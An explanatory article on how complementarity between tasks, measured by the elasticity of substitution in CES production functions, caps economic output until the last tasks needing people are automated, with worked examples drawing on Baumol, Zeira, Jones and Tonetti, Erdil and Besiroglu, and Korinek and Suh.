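# Why output stays bounded until the last essential task is automated

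## What does it mean for tasks to be complements?

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a set of tasks. People do some of the tasks, machines do the rest, and the results have to be combined to make a product. Tasks are complements when plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. A faster computer does little to speed up the research if deciding takes as long as before.

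If the tasks in a whole economy are complements, total output would stay finite even if machines could do most tasks in unlimited amounts, because the tasks left to people would limit it. How much they limit it depends on how strongly tasks complement one another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma).

### Two tasks

Consider a law office with two tasks, drafting contracts and negotiating them, where an ordinary deal needs one unit of each. Software drafts ten units a day, while the lawyers negotiate only one. The surplus drafting still helps because good drafts leave less to haggle over, so suppose the office closes 1.82 deals a day. If the software doubles its drafting to twenty units, the office closes 1.90 deals, a gain of 5 percent. If the lawyers double their negotiating instead, with drafting still at ten, the office closes 3.33, a gain of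 83 percent.

These figures come from a formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced in 1961, as Biddle (2020) recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. For two equally important tasks, the form that *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) also uses, it reads:

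Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. The exponent ρ (rho) expresses σ in a form more convenient for algebra, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). ρ is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ is exactly one, and between zero and one when σ is above one. Some texts use the opposite sign for ρ. Fonseca, in *The Elasticity of Substitution*, writes σ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a positive ρ there corresponds to a negative ρ here.

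The law office has σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1. Raising a number to the power −1 gives its reciprocal, so output is 1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1) = 1.82. More drafting by the software shrinks the 1/10 towards zero, but the negotiating term stays at ½, so output never quite reaches 2.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also explain the elasticity in terms of prices. If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, a buyer seeking the most output from a fixed budget raises its relative quantity by σ percent. With σ = 0.5 that is only half a percent, so spending on the cheaper input falls. Similarly, as food became plentiful, people spent a smaller part of their income on it. In the law office, drafting is ten times as plentiful as negotiating, but each unit is worth only a hundredth as much, so drafting receives about 9 percent of all spending. This share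 also measures the benefit of extra drafting, since 1 percent more of it raises output by 0.09 percent. With twenty units of drafting, the share is below 5 percent.

### The same inputs at different values of σ

The table keeps negotiating at one unit and puts three amounts of drafting through the formula.

| σ | ρ | Usual name | Output with 10 units of drafting | With 20 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
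| Infinite | 1 | Perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 10.50 | 500.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Gross substitutes | 4.33 | 7.49 | 266 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 3.16 | 4.47 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | −1 | Gross complements | 1.82 | 1.90 | 1.998 |
| 0.2 | −4 | Gross complements | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Towards 0 | Towards −∞ | Leontief | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If σ were above one, the office could do without its lawyers. At σ = 2, ten units of drafting and no negotiating would still produce 2.5 deals.

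At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, because 1/ρ means dividing by zero. As ρ approaches zero, however, output approaches √(X₁·X₂), the two-task version of the Cobb-Douglas function. Both tasks are now essential, since output is zero if either input is zero. But with any fixed, nonzero amount of negotiating, more drafting still raises output without limit. A million units of drafting and one unit of negotiating would give a thousand deals. A task is therefore essential when σ is one or less, but a shortage of it puts a finite limit on output only when σ is below one.

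The bottom row is the Leontief limit, in which the office needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Trammell and Korinek's examples are left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels. A short argument shows why the formula ends up there. Call the amount of the scarcer task m and take it outside the brackets:

Y = m·(½·(X₁/m)^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

The ratio X₁/m is at least one, so raising it to a negative power gives a number between zero and one, and the bracketed term is between ½ and 1. Output therefore lies between m and m·2^(σ/(1−σ)). The upper bound is 2m for σ = 0.5, 1.19m for σ = 0.2, and 1.007m for σ = 0.01. As σ goes to zero, the upper bound falls to m, and in the limit output equals the smaller of the two inputs.

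*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) illustrates the idea with a formula that leaves out the two halves, and states that total output can be no larger than the output of the scarcest task. In the law office, total output is larger, at 1.82, while the scarcest task's output is 1. This is because the halves change the units, and without them the office's total output would be 0.91. With either formula, an unlimited supply of one task leaves total output finite.

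### A whole economy of tasks

An economy has far more than two tasks, so economists line them up along an interval from 0 to 1 and replace the sum by an integral:

Y = A·(∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The letter i is a task's position on the line, and Xᵢ is the amount of that task. The integral adds up the amounts of all tasks, each raised to the power ρ. The outer exponent 1/ρ undoes that power, so doubling the amount of every task doubles output. A is productivity that isn't specific to any task, such as gains from better organisation. The line has length one, so the length of any stretch is the fraction of all tasks it contains. Every task has the same weight in this version, while Jones and Tonetti allow some to matter more than others.

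In the simplest version of the model, one unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once a task is automated, one unit of capital (machines, computers, software) can do the same, so people and machines are perfect substitutes within that task and the cheaper one does it. The tasks themselves are still complements, so a machine that replaces the person who drafts makes the person who negotiates more valuable. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) states explicitly that σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks and has no bearing on how well capital replaces labour within one.

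Whether tasks are complements then depends a good deal on where one task stops and the next begins. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines tasks very narrowly, as single performances such as the review of one contract. Either a person or a machine can do any given review, but the paper treats reviews done by AI and reviews done by people as imperfect substitutes. It assumes a σ of 0.5 between them, the same as between quite different kinds of work, though estimates in the literature range from below one to above one.

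Let β (beta) be the automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines do, and let h = 1 − β be the human share. The economy has K units of capital and L units of labour. Each extra unit put into the same task adds less than the one before, and the tasks are alike, so output is highest when capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labour spreads evenly over the human ones. Every automated task gets K/β and every human task gets L/h. The integral collapses into two terms:

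Y = A·(β·(K/β)^ρ + h·(L/h)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This holds as long as K/β is greater than L/h, meaning that machines are more plentiful in their tasks than people are in theirs. Otherwise firms would have a reason to keep people on some tasks that machines could do.

The law office is a special case with A = 1, β = ½, K = 5 and L = 0.5. Each automated task gets ten units, each human task gets one, and output at σ = 0.5 is again 1.82. Doubling the capital raises output only to 1.90, as before. If capital instead stays at 5 and half of the remaining human tasks are automated, β rises to 0.75. Each automated task then gets 6.67 units instead of 10, but the workers have half as many tasks and supply two units to each. Output rises to 4.21. In this economy, automating new tasks raises output far more than adding machines to tasks already automated.

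### Baumol, Zeira and the model that joined them

The older half of this model has no machines in it and comes from Baumol (1967), *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. Baumol divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of work grows steadily, and a sector where it hardly grows at all. His extreme example of the second was a half-hour horn quintet, which will always take two and a half hours of labour to perform. Wages in the two sectors rise together because workers can move between them. Rising productivity offsets the higher wages in manufacturing but not in musical performance, so the cost of a performance rises without limit relative to the cost of a manufactured good. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease.

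Growth depends on how buyers respond, and Baumol worked through two cases, which correspond to two rows of the table. If people keep splitting their spending between the sectors in the same proportions (σ = 1), the slow sector's output shrinks towards nothing relative to the other's. If they consume the two in a fixed ratio (the Leontief limit), workers have to keep moving into the slow sector, and the economy's growth rate sinks towards zero. In this fixed-ratio case, if half the workers start in each sector and productivity in the progressive one rises by 2 percent a year, Baumol's formula gives output growth of 1 percent a year at first. A century later, output grows by about 0.24 percent a year, and 88 percent of the workers are in the sector that never improves.

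The other half is due to Joseph Zeira. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) he analysed innovations that lower the need for labour and raise the need for capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. A later paper, Nakamura and Zeira (2018), *Automation and Unemployment*, gives the reason: where wages are low, producers prefer workers to machines. In its simplest form the model combines tasks with σ = 1. With equally important tasks, and up to a constant, output is then

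Y = A·K^β·L^(1−β)

Output has no ceiling when σ = 1. If half the tasks are automated, multiplying capital by a hundred raises output tenfold, and doing so again raises it another tenfold, with the same workers doing the same tasks. This happens because the price of machine work falls exactly as fast as its quantity rises, so its share of costs stays at β and 1 percent more capital always adds β percent to output. When σ is below one, the price falls faster than the quantity rises, so the cost share shrinks and each additional 1 percent of capital adds less to output.

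However, Zeira's model fits the historical record badly. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that long-run growth in the model depends on β, the automated share. If A grows at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − β). With g at 1 percent, raising β from one third to two thirds would double growth from 1.5 to 3 percent and also double capital's share of income. But in the United States, growth and capital's share were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued throughout. Nakamura and Zeira concede a similar point about the 1998 model, in which labour's share of output eventually goes to zero.

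Aghion and colleagues (circulated 2017, published 2019) kept Zeira's account of automation but lowered σ to below one. (The printed equation has ρ > 0, a misprint that an annotated copy on Stanford's website corrects to ρ < 0.) In their model, Baumol's slow sector is the set of tasks people still do, and his progressive sector is the set machines do. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while accumulating capital in the tasks already automated lowers it, because the price of their output falls so far. If these two effects roughly balance, the shares of capital and labour can end up about where they started after a century of automation.

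Setting σ below one is contested, including by Zeira himself. Nakamura and Zeira want a model in which the economy keeps adding new tasks and producers willingly adopt them, and they show that this requires σ above one. When tasks are complements, a new task is one more thing that has to get done, and it spreads workers more thinly. Jones and Tonetti accept this logic but define tasks differently. Tilling the soil is a task farmers have always had, and the ox and plough, and later the satellite-guided tractor, are new procedures for doing it. The list of tasks then stays fixed while the ways of doing them multiply, so σ can remain below one. "Repair the computer" fits this definition less well, and they grant that it would be worth building a model with new varieties of goods, each bringing its own tasks.

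## How high is the ceiling on output while some tasks still need people?

When σ is below one, total output has a ceiling even if machine output is unlimited, and the formula for a whole economy of tasks gives the height of that ceiling. If people still do 1 percent of the tasks, unlimited machine output might leave total output unchanged or multiply it by ten thousand, depending on σ and on what happens to the workers whose tasks the machines take over.

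### Deriving the ceiling

Start with an economy in which people do everything. Its L workers spread evenly over the tasks, every task gets L units of labour, and output is A·L. Machines then take over a fraction β of the tasks and turn out X times as much of each as the workers did. The people on the remaining tasks carry on exactly as before. Compared with the all-human economy, output becomes

Y/(A·L) = (β·X^ρ + h)^(1/ρ)

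The first term in the brackets represents machines and the second represents people. If β = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, the machine term is 0.99/X, and the human term is always 0.01. At X = 10, the machine term is 0.099 and output is 9.2 times its starting level. At X = 100, the machine term is 0.0099 and output is 50 times its starting level. At X = 1,000, the machine term is 0.00099 and output is 91 times its starting level. As X grows without limit, the machine term goes to zero and output approaches 1/0.01, or 100 times its starting level.

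The same thing happens at any σ below one, because ρ is then negative and a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. What remains is h^(1/ρ). Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1−σ), the ceiling relative to the all-human economy is

h^(−σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are.

This leaves most of the workforce with nothing useful to do. The people who used to do the other 99 percent of tasks can keep at it, but beside unlimited machines their work adds nothing. Suppose instead that they all move to the tasks that still need people. Each of those tasks now gets L/h units of labour, which is 100 times as much as before when h is 1 percent. Output at the ceiling depends only on these tasks, so it rises in the same proportion, by a factor of 1/h:

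h^(−1/(1−σ)) if freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

The second expression appears in Aghion and colleagues' model as a factor that multiplies the labour force. They describe automation as labour-augmenting, because it has the same effect as making each worker more productive, and as capital-depleting, because a given stock of machines has to cover more tasks. Once machines are unlimited, spreading them over more tasks no longer lowers output, and only the effect on labour is left.

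The table gives both ceilings as multiples of the all-human economy's output.

| Human share (h) | Freed workers | σ → 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 10% | Move | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 1% | Stay | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 1% | Move | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | Stay | 1 | 19 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | Move | 1,000 | 19,300 | 1,000,000 |

The number 100 appears at h = 1 percent for two unrelated reasons. With σ = 0.5 and no one moving between tasks, it reflects how far plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. In the Leontief limit, machine work can't make up for scarce human work at all, so the whole gain comes from having 100 times as many people on each remaining task.

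The labour term in a paper's formula shows which ceiling it implies, even when the paper doesn't spell it out. The human share enters as h·L^ρ if workers freed by automation don't move to the remaining tasks, and as h^(1/σ)·L^ρ if they do. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses the second form and notes that output stays bounded as capital grows when the elasticity is below one. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) spreads capital over the automated tasks but leaves labour on each remaining task at L, so freed workers don't raise its output.

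### The Leontief case and Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know the 1/h result as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. If a fraction h of the running time has to happen in sequence and N processors share the rest, the program runs faster by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/N)

A program that takes 100 hours on one processor, with one of those hours strictly sequential, takes 1.99 hours on 100 processors, which is about 50 times as fast. With unlimited processors it still takes an hour, so the speed-up can't exceed 100 times.

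Amdahl's law assumes that the time a computer saves on one job goes to the next. In an office, the gain depends on whether the people whose time is freed can do the remaining work. In a law practice where every deal needs drafting and negotiating in fixed proportions, a lawyer might spend 90 percent of the week drafting and 10 percent negotiating. If software makes drafting instant, this lawyer can negotiate all week and close ten times as many deals. But if nine people draft and a tenth negotiates, and none of the nine can negotiate, the office closes only as many deals as before.

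*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI, treating the novel part of the work as the sequential fraction. It also raises John Gustafson's standard reply from 1988, that people with more processors tend to run bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If only the parallel part grows, the sequential part becomes a smaller fraction of the whole. In legal work, the equivalent would be longer and more careful contracts for the same number of deals. The value of that extra drafting depends on σ. It is worth nothing in the Leontief limit, but it is worth something if a better draft saves even a little negotiating.

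### Unlimited software and unlimited cognitive work

The ceilings so far depend on h, a fraction of the number of tasks, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti criticize earlier versions of the result for this and restate the result in terms of cost shares, which national accounts report.

Their derivation is short. Sort the tasks into a group that machines will supply without limit and a group that stays as it is. In a competitive economy, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the sum inside the brackets of the CES formula. If the first group has cost share s, then making it unlimited removes a fraction s of that sum and leaves 1 − s. Raising what is left to the power 1/ρ gives

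new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The law office with ten units of drafting and one of negotiating is an easy check on the formula. Drafting received one eleventh of spending, and σ was 0.5. The formula gives a gain of 10 percent, which takes output from 1.82 deals a day to the ceiling of 2.

Jones and Tonetti first apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If machines performed all of software's current tasks with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, by 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by 6 percent at σ = 0.75. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones turned the σ = 0.5 result into a rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule is useful for small shares, but it holds only near σ = 0.5.

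The second case is more speculative. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. If the output of cognitive work, a third of the economy, became unlimited, GDP would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75. At their preferred σ of 0.3, they report a gain of 18 percent, though the formula gives just under 19.

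Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, reports a gain of 19 percent for what sounds like a larger case, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs. For one half, the formula gives 35 percent at σ = 0.3 and 19 percent only at σ = 0.2. Such figures are hard to interpret without both the share and the elasticity.

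### A hundredfold rise from nearly the same formula

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a very different number. They asked whether AI could cause a burst of very fast growth even if it never changed the long-run growth rate. Such a one-time rise in output is called a level effect, and a large enough one would look explosive if it arrived within a few years.

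Their model economy has a fixed stock of inputs, which they deliberately leave unspecified, spread evenly across a range of complementary tasks. AI then automates all but a fraction f of the tasks, so cheaply that they treat its input to those tasks as infinite. The original inputs all move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/f times as much as before. Output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the second ceiling with f in place of h. If f is one tenth and σ is 0.5, that is a 100-fold increase.

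One paper reports a gain of 18 percent and the other a factor of 100, though both use the same CES function and assume infinite machine productivity. Three differences explain the gap. Jones and Tonetti's formula, worked out exactly, puts output at 1.19 times its old level in their cognitive case. If AI takes over nine tenths of the economy instead of one third, the multiple rises to 2.7. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3 as well, it rises to 10. If the freed inputs can also move to the remaining tasks, it rises to 100.

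In that order, reallocation contributes the most, a factor of ten. Jones and Tonetti leave it out of these exercises by assuming no other changes. If the cognitive workers in their example moved into the other human tasks and doubled the labour there, GDP would rise by 48 percent at σ = 0.3, well over twice the original gain. It would not rise further because a third of GDP comes from tasks that machines already do, and the supply of those machines hasn't changed. For software the correction is small in absolute terms, since the freed workers would add only about another 2 percent of GDP even if the whole cost of software were wages.

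The values of σ differ partly because the evidence is interpreted differently. Erdil and Besiroglu use a survey of US estimates, which puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, as a guide to the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, because firms' ability to switch tasks from people to machines makes capital and labour appear easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that a σ below about one third would block massive increases in output. In their example, though, even the Leontief limit allows a tenfold gain, because all the inputs end up on a tenth of the tasks.

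### Counting tasks, counting costs and choosing a baseline

In an all-human economy with identical tasks, 90 percent of the tasks also account for 90 percent of the costs, so Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same ceiling as the one without reallocation. The two ceilings differ once machines already do part of the work. Jones and Tonetti had a language model classify tasks one by one and estimated that machines did 81 percent of the tasks in US private business in 2023. Capital received only 42 percent of income, so those tasks accounted for about two fifths of the costs, because machine work is plentiful and therefore cheap.

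Now suppose that the machines doing those 81 percent of tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. The cost-share formula, with s at 0.42 and σ at 0.3, gives a gain of 26 percent over 2023 output. The task-count formula, with h at 0.19 and workers concentrated on the human tasks, gives output 10.7 times that of an all-human economy. The two results differ because they use different baselines. If people are equally productive at every task, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their simulations, the 2023 economy already produces about 8.5 times what its workforce could produce without machines. Multiplying 8.5 by 1.26 gives 10.7, so nearly all of the larger gain has already happened.

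The baseline matters just as much in Jones and Tonetti's future scenario, where machines do 95 percent of tasks without limit and people do the last 5 percent forever. They write that this would raise output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Elsewhere they give the factor for labour concentrated on the remaining tasks, which is 72 at 95 percent. Both figures are measured from an economy in which people do every task. Measured from 2023, with the shares above, the results are much closer together.

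| Output with 95% of tasks automated, σ = 0.3 | Workers stay | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to an all-human economy | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| Relative to US private business in 2023 | 2.2 times | 8.5 times |

Any of the four numbers could accurately describe what happens when machines do 95 percent of the work. The bottom row is the relevant one for a forecast, and its right-hand figure is roughly four times its left-hand one. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold rise applies to present-day world output, but their calculation treats today's inputs as if they were spread evenly over all tasks, with no plentiful machine work among them. Their f is therefore best read as a share of today's costs. Reading it as a share of all the tasks people have ever done would greatly overstate the gain still to come, because part of that gain has already happened.

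Verbal summaries can easily omit these distinctions. Jones remarks in his slides that making 17 out of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links are equal tasks and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if workers stay in their current tasks and 15-fold if they can move to the remaining three. Whether either increase counts as modest depends on how many of the 17 links were already strong.

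### How much machine output is enough?

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that the convenient assumption of infinite input can exaggerate the gain. If AI only ever adds nine times the original input to each task it automates, output could reach at most ten times its original level even with every task automated, because each task would have ten times its original input. With a tenth of the tasks left to people, output could reach at most 9.1 times its original level, whatever σ is. The formula with infinite input gives 100 times.

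At σ = 0.5, machines would have to supply about 90 times the original amount of every automated task to bring output halfway to the hundredfold ceiling. As σ approaches one, the ceiling rises far beyond what real machines could reach. At 0.87, the top of Erdil and Besiroglu's range, with a tenth of the tasks left to people, output could rise nearly 50-million-fold. In 2023 they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people they count in the US labour force. Chips have multiplied since, but an economy with limited capital could still spend a long time far below the ceiling.

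This warning applies less to Jones and Tonetti's small numbers. When σ is 0.3, the machine term shrinks quickly as machines are added. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and workers can move freely between tasks, 100 times the original machine supply is enough to bring output to 98 percent of its ceiling. A low ceiling is therefore a good approximation of output even when machines are merely abundant, but a very high ceiling mostly means that something other than human tasks will limit output first.

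Erdil and Besiroglu know of no good evidence on f, and they see no obvious reason in this model why it should be below a quarter. At σ = 0.5, setting f to a quarter would cut the gain from 100-fold to 16-fold. They also concede that the rise in output could take so many years that growth never looks explosive. For these reasons, they consider this argument weaker than their others for explosive growth.

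### Can freed workers do the remaining tasks?

Most models in this literature let workers move freely. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, a fixed workforce moves without friction between private firms and public services, and displacement means that capital takes over tasks without reducing the number of people employed. Free movement is a reasonable assumption when automation covers part of a job. A programmer who no longer writes routine code can spend that time working out what the customer wants. It is a much stronger assumption when a whole occupation is automated at once, as would happen to truck drivers if trucks drove themselves.

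History suggests that workers do move to other tasks in the long run. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) notes that automation is an old process that has not so far led to persistently high unemployment. If Jones and Tonetti's estimates are roughly right, the human share of tasks in US private business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, and workers moved into the tasks that remained. People can also take some of the gain as free time. In the 2019 paper's model, everyone works fewer hours so that the number of jobs stays the same. That may be good for workers, but the hours they no longer work don't raise the ceiling on output.

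Some freed workers may move to the remaining tasks while others do not. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI investment and automation, leaves out these intermediate cases because decisions about where people work and how much to invest in AI would then depend on each other. The ceiling alone is easier to calculate. With h = 1 percent and σ = 0.3, it is 7.2 if nobody moves and 720 if everyone does. Suppose that only one freed worker in ten ever takes up a remaining task, and that these workers spread evenly. Because so few tasks remain, each still ends up with almost 11 times its original labour, and the ceiling is 78, more than ten times as high as if nobody had moved.

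But this result depends heavily on freed workers spreading evenly across the remaining tasks. If half of those tasks are closed to newcomers because they require a rare talent or a licence, all the freed workers move into the other half, which then has 199 times its original labour. Labour in the closed half stays the same, and the ceiling is only 9.7, barely above the 7.2 of an economy in which nobody moves. The closed tasks now limit output, so adding people elsewhere helps about as little as adding machines does.

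The height of the ceiling depends on whether every remaining task can absorb more people, which can't be determined by counting how many workers find new jobs. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Many people could learn the first three, given time. Hardly anyone could learn to play professional sport, but the rest of the economy probably doesn't need more of it. The ceiling with full reallocation is plausible if the last human tasks resemble care work, but much too high if they resemble surgery. Retraining and new ways of organising the work could let more people do some of the tasks that can't absorb them at first, so the lower ceiling is more convincing for the first years after a wave of automation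 than for the decades after it.

### Better tools for the people who remain

Both ceilings also assume that the amount one person can do in an hour stays fixed on tasks that still need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, questions this assumption for tasks that people and machines do together, where better machines might make people more productive. It also predicts that inventors will target the tasks that hold up the rest, because improving those would be the most profitable. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks at once and can't be directed at the bottlenecks.

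If people become twice as productive at every remaining task, the ceiling doubles, whatever σ is. Jones and Tonetti would describe most such cases differently. In their framework, a computer never makes anyone better at a purely human task. It takes over a neighbouring task and leaves the person more time for the rest. A nurse with automatic record-keeping doesn't comfort patients any faster, but has more time to do it. The gain then comes from a smaller h and from reallocation, so adding a separate productivity boost would count it twice. The objection still applies to work that can't be divided this way, such as surgery in which a robot steadies the surgeon's hand.

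## How large is the gap between 99 and 100 percent automation?

The gain from automating the last 1 percent of tasks depends on how many machines the economy has. With a limited number, the gain can be nothing or almost all of output. It is infinite only if the supply of machines is unlimited, because output then has a ceiling until every task is automated.

### Too few machines for the tasks they could do

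The formula for a whole economy of tasks holds only if machines are more plentiful in their tasks than people are in theirs. Suppose an economy has nine units of capital and one unit of labour, A is 1, and machines can do 99 percent of the tasks. If people did only the other 1 percent, each human task would get 100 units of labour and each automated task about nine units of capital. At σ = 0.5, output would be 9.2. Firms can raise output to 10 by keeping a tenth of the workforce on the human tasks and moving the rest to tasks that machines can also do, so that every task gets ten units of capital or labour.

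Output is always highest when every task gets the same amount, provided the economy can manage it. The line of tasks has length one, so an even spread gives each task K + L units. The human tasks then need h·(K + L) units of labour, and only L units exist. An even spread is therefore possible only if h·(K + L) is no larger than L, which rearranges to

β ≥ (K/L)/(1 + K/L)

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive this threshold and use it to divide economies into two regions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can perform every task people can.) Below the threshold, labour is scarce, people do only the human tasks, and the earlier formula applies. With its terms collected, it reads:

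Y = A·(β^(1/σ)·K^ρ + h^(1/σ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At or above the threshold, output is simply

Y = A·(K + L)

In this second region, output no longer depends on the share of tasks that can be automated, because the economy already has too few machines to do all the tasks they could do.

If one "machine" means enough capital to do one person's work, K/L is the number of machines per worker. With one machine per worker the threshold is 50 percent, with nine it is 90 percent, and with 99 it is 99 percent. In an economy that is 99 percent automated, human tasks therefore hold back output only when there are more than 99 machines per worker.

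The threshold does not depend on the elasticity σ, although the ceiling depends on it heavily. σ measures how much output an economy loses when labour and capital are spread unevenly across tasks. Whether an even spread is possible depends only on how many units of each there are and which tasks they can do. Korinek and Suh require σ to be above zero because their formula divides by it, but counting units gives the same threshold in the Leontief limit, where σ approaches zero.

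The two formulas also join smoothly at the threshold. Automating a task raises output only because there are more machines per automated task than people per remaining task. As β approaches the threshold, that difference shrinks to zero, and so does the gain from automating one more task.

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, found the same division by adding machines instead of automating more tasks. In his model, a job has two complementary parts, and machines can do only one of them. While machines are scarce, people work on both parts, and an extra machine is a perfect substitute for an extra person. Once there are enough machines to take over the automatable part, everyone moves to the other part. People and machines are then complements, and output per worker approaches a fixed limit.

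An economy can therefore cross the threshold in either direction. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI automates a large batch of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of harder ones. The economy enters the second region because it has too few machines for all the newly automated work. It returns to the first region around year nine, after enough investment, and human tasks limit output again.

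### How much automation could the present capital stock use?

Korinek and Suh illustrate the threshold with two economies whose capital stocks are fixed. The first has one machine per worker and σ = 0.5, and going from no automation to full automation doubles its output. The second has ten machines per worker and σ = 0.2, and its output rises elevenfold. The first economy reaches its full gain once half its tasks are automated, and the second once 91 percent are. Further automation adds nothing to output until the economy builds more machines.

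The simulations start from more realistic numbers, chosen so that labour receives about two thirds of income. Machines do 61 percent of the tasks, and there are 4.6 machines per worker, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. If every remaining task became automatable overnight, the formulas give an immediate rise in output of about 31 percent. Automating only 82 percent of tasks would give the same rise.

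The result is similar for a much more automated economy. Suppose machines already do 81 percent of tasks, capital receives 42 percent of income, σ is 0.3, and people and machines are equally productive at every task. These assumptions imply about nine machines per worker and a threshold of 90 percent. Automating everything overnight would then raise output by about 19 percent. With either set of numbers, going from 99 to 100 percent automation would not raise output at first.

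Even these gains may be too large, since the formulas let existing capital move to any task at once, when in practice a blast furnace, for example, can't review contracts. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh suppose that each newly automated group of tasks needs its own kind of capital, such as computing power, and that none of it exists at first. People initially keep doing the tasks, and machines replace them only as fast as firms can build the hardware. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2026 to 2030 also treat capital as slow to adjust over those years, though very elastic in the long run.

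Computing power, however, is growing much faster than other capital. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. If the chips did nothing but research, there would be about one machine per researcher, and automating more than half of research tasks would bring no immediate benefit. But the chips' total computing power has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, there would be 99 machines per researcher in five and a half years, and automating the last 1 percent of research tasks would then start to matter.

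### The same 1 percent with more and more capital

The table compares three levels of automation as capital grows, with L and A fixed at 1, σ fixed at 0.5, and workers free to move between tasks.

| Units of capital (K) | Output at β = 99% | At β = 99.9% | At β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 926 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 9,921 | 10,001 |
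| 1,000,000 | 9,903 | 500,500 | 1,000,001 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Unlimited |

At K = 100, the economy with 99 percent automation has only just passed the point where human tasks start to limit output, and full automation would raise its output by one part in a million. Full automation would nearly double output at K = 10,000 and multiply it by 101 at K = 1,000,000. In every row, the same one unit of labour does the same human tasks.

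For σ = 0.5 the gain has a simple formula. Write k for machines per worker. Once k exceeds β/h, automating all the remaining tasks raises output by a fraction

(h·k − β)²/k

When k is far above that point, the gain is close to h²·k. At 99 percent automation, human tasks start to limit output at about 100 machines per worker, but full automation doesn't double output until there are about 10,000. At 99.9 percent, these numbers are about 1,000 and 1,000,000. Between these two thresholds, human tasks limit output a little, but extra machines still provide most of their benefit.

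The width of that middle range depends on σ, but the threshold does not. With 10,000 units of capital and 99 percent automation, output is 5,050 at σ = 0.5, 719 at σ = 0.3, and 100 in the Leontief limit. Full automation gives 10,001 in all three cases. When tasks are strong complements, automating the last 1 percent becomes valuable almost as soon as the economy crosses the threshold.

These results also depend on displaced workers being able to move into the remaining human tasks. If they can only work alongside the machines, then with σ = 0.5, output at 99 percent automation is about 51 instead of 101 when K = 100, and 99 instead of 5,050 when K = 10,000. The gap to full automation opens at a much lower K, because the human tasks don't receive the extra labour that kept their output level with that of the automated tasks.

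### How long can 99 percent keep up?

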